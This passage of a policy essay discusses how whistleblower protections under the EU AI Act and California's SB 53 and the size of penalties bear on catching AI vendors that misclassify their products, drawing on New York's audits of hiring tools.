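Whistleblowers can supply evidence of intent, which auditors are least likely to find. An email in which a manager writes "call it preparatory and nobody will check" would expose the company to a fine under Article 80 of the EU AI Act, rather than only a requirement to correct the mistake. Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and Article 85 lets anyone complain to an authority. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. Neither law clearly protects a researcher who talks informally with a private evaluator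 such as METR. Whistleblower protection also does little when nobody inside the company has noticed the error.

Higher penalties are the easiest remedy to enact, but the chance of being caught may be too close to zero for them to deter vendors. In New York, a larger fine would have changed little while the city was finding one problem where state auditors found 17. Large fines can also give a vendor another reason not to study how recruiters use its product. The EU could counter this by fining providers that failed to make reasonable enquiries and reducing the fine for those that correct a wrong classification before an authority contacts them. Now, a vendor that waits to be caught and then complies on time may pay no more than one that came forward at once.
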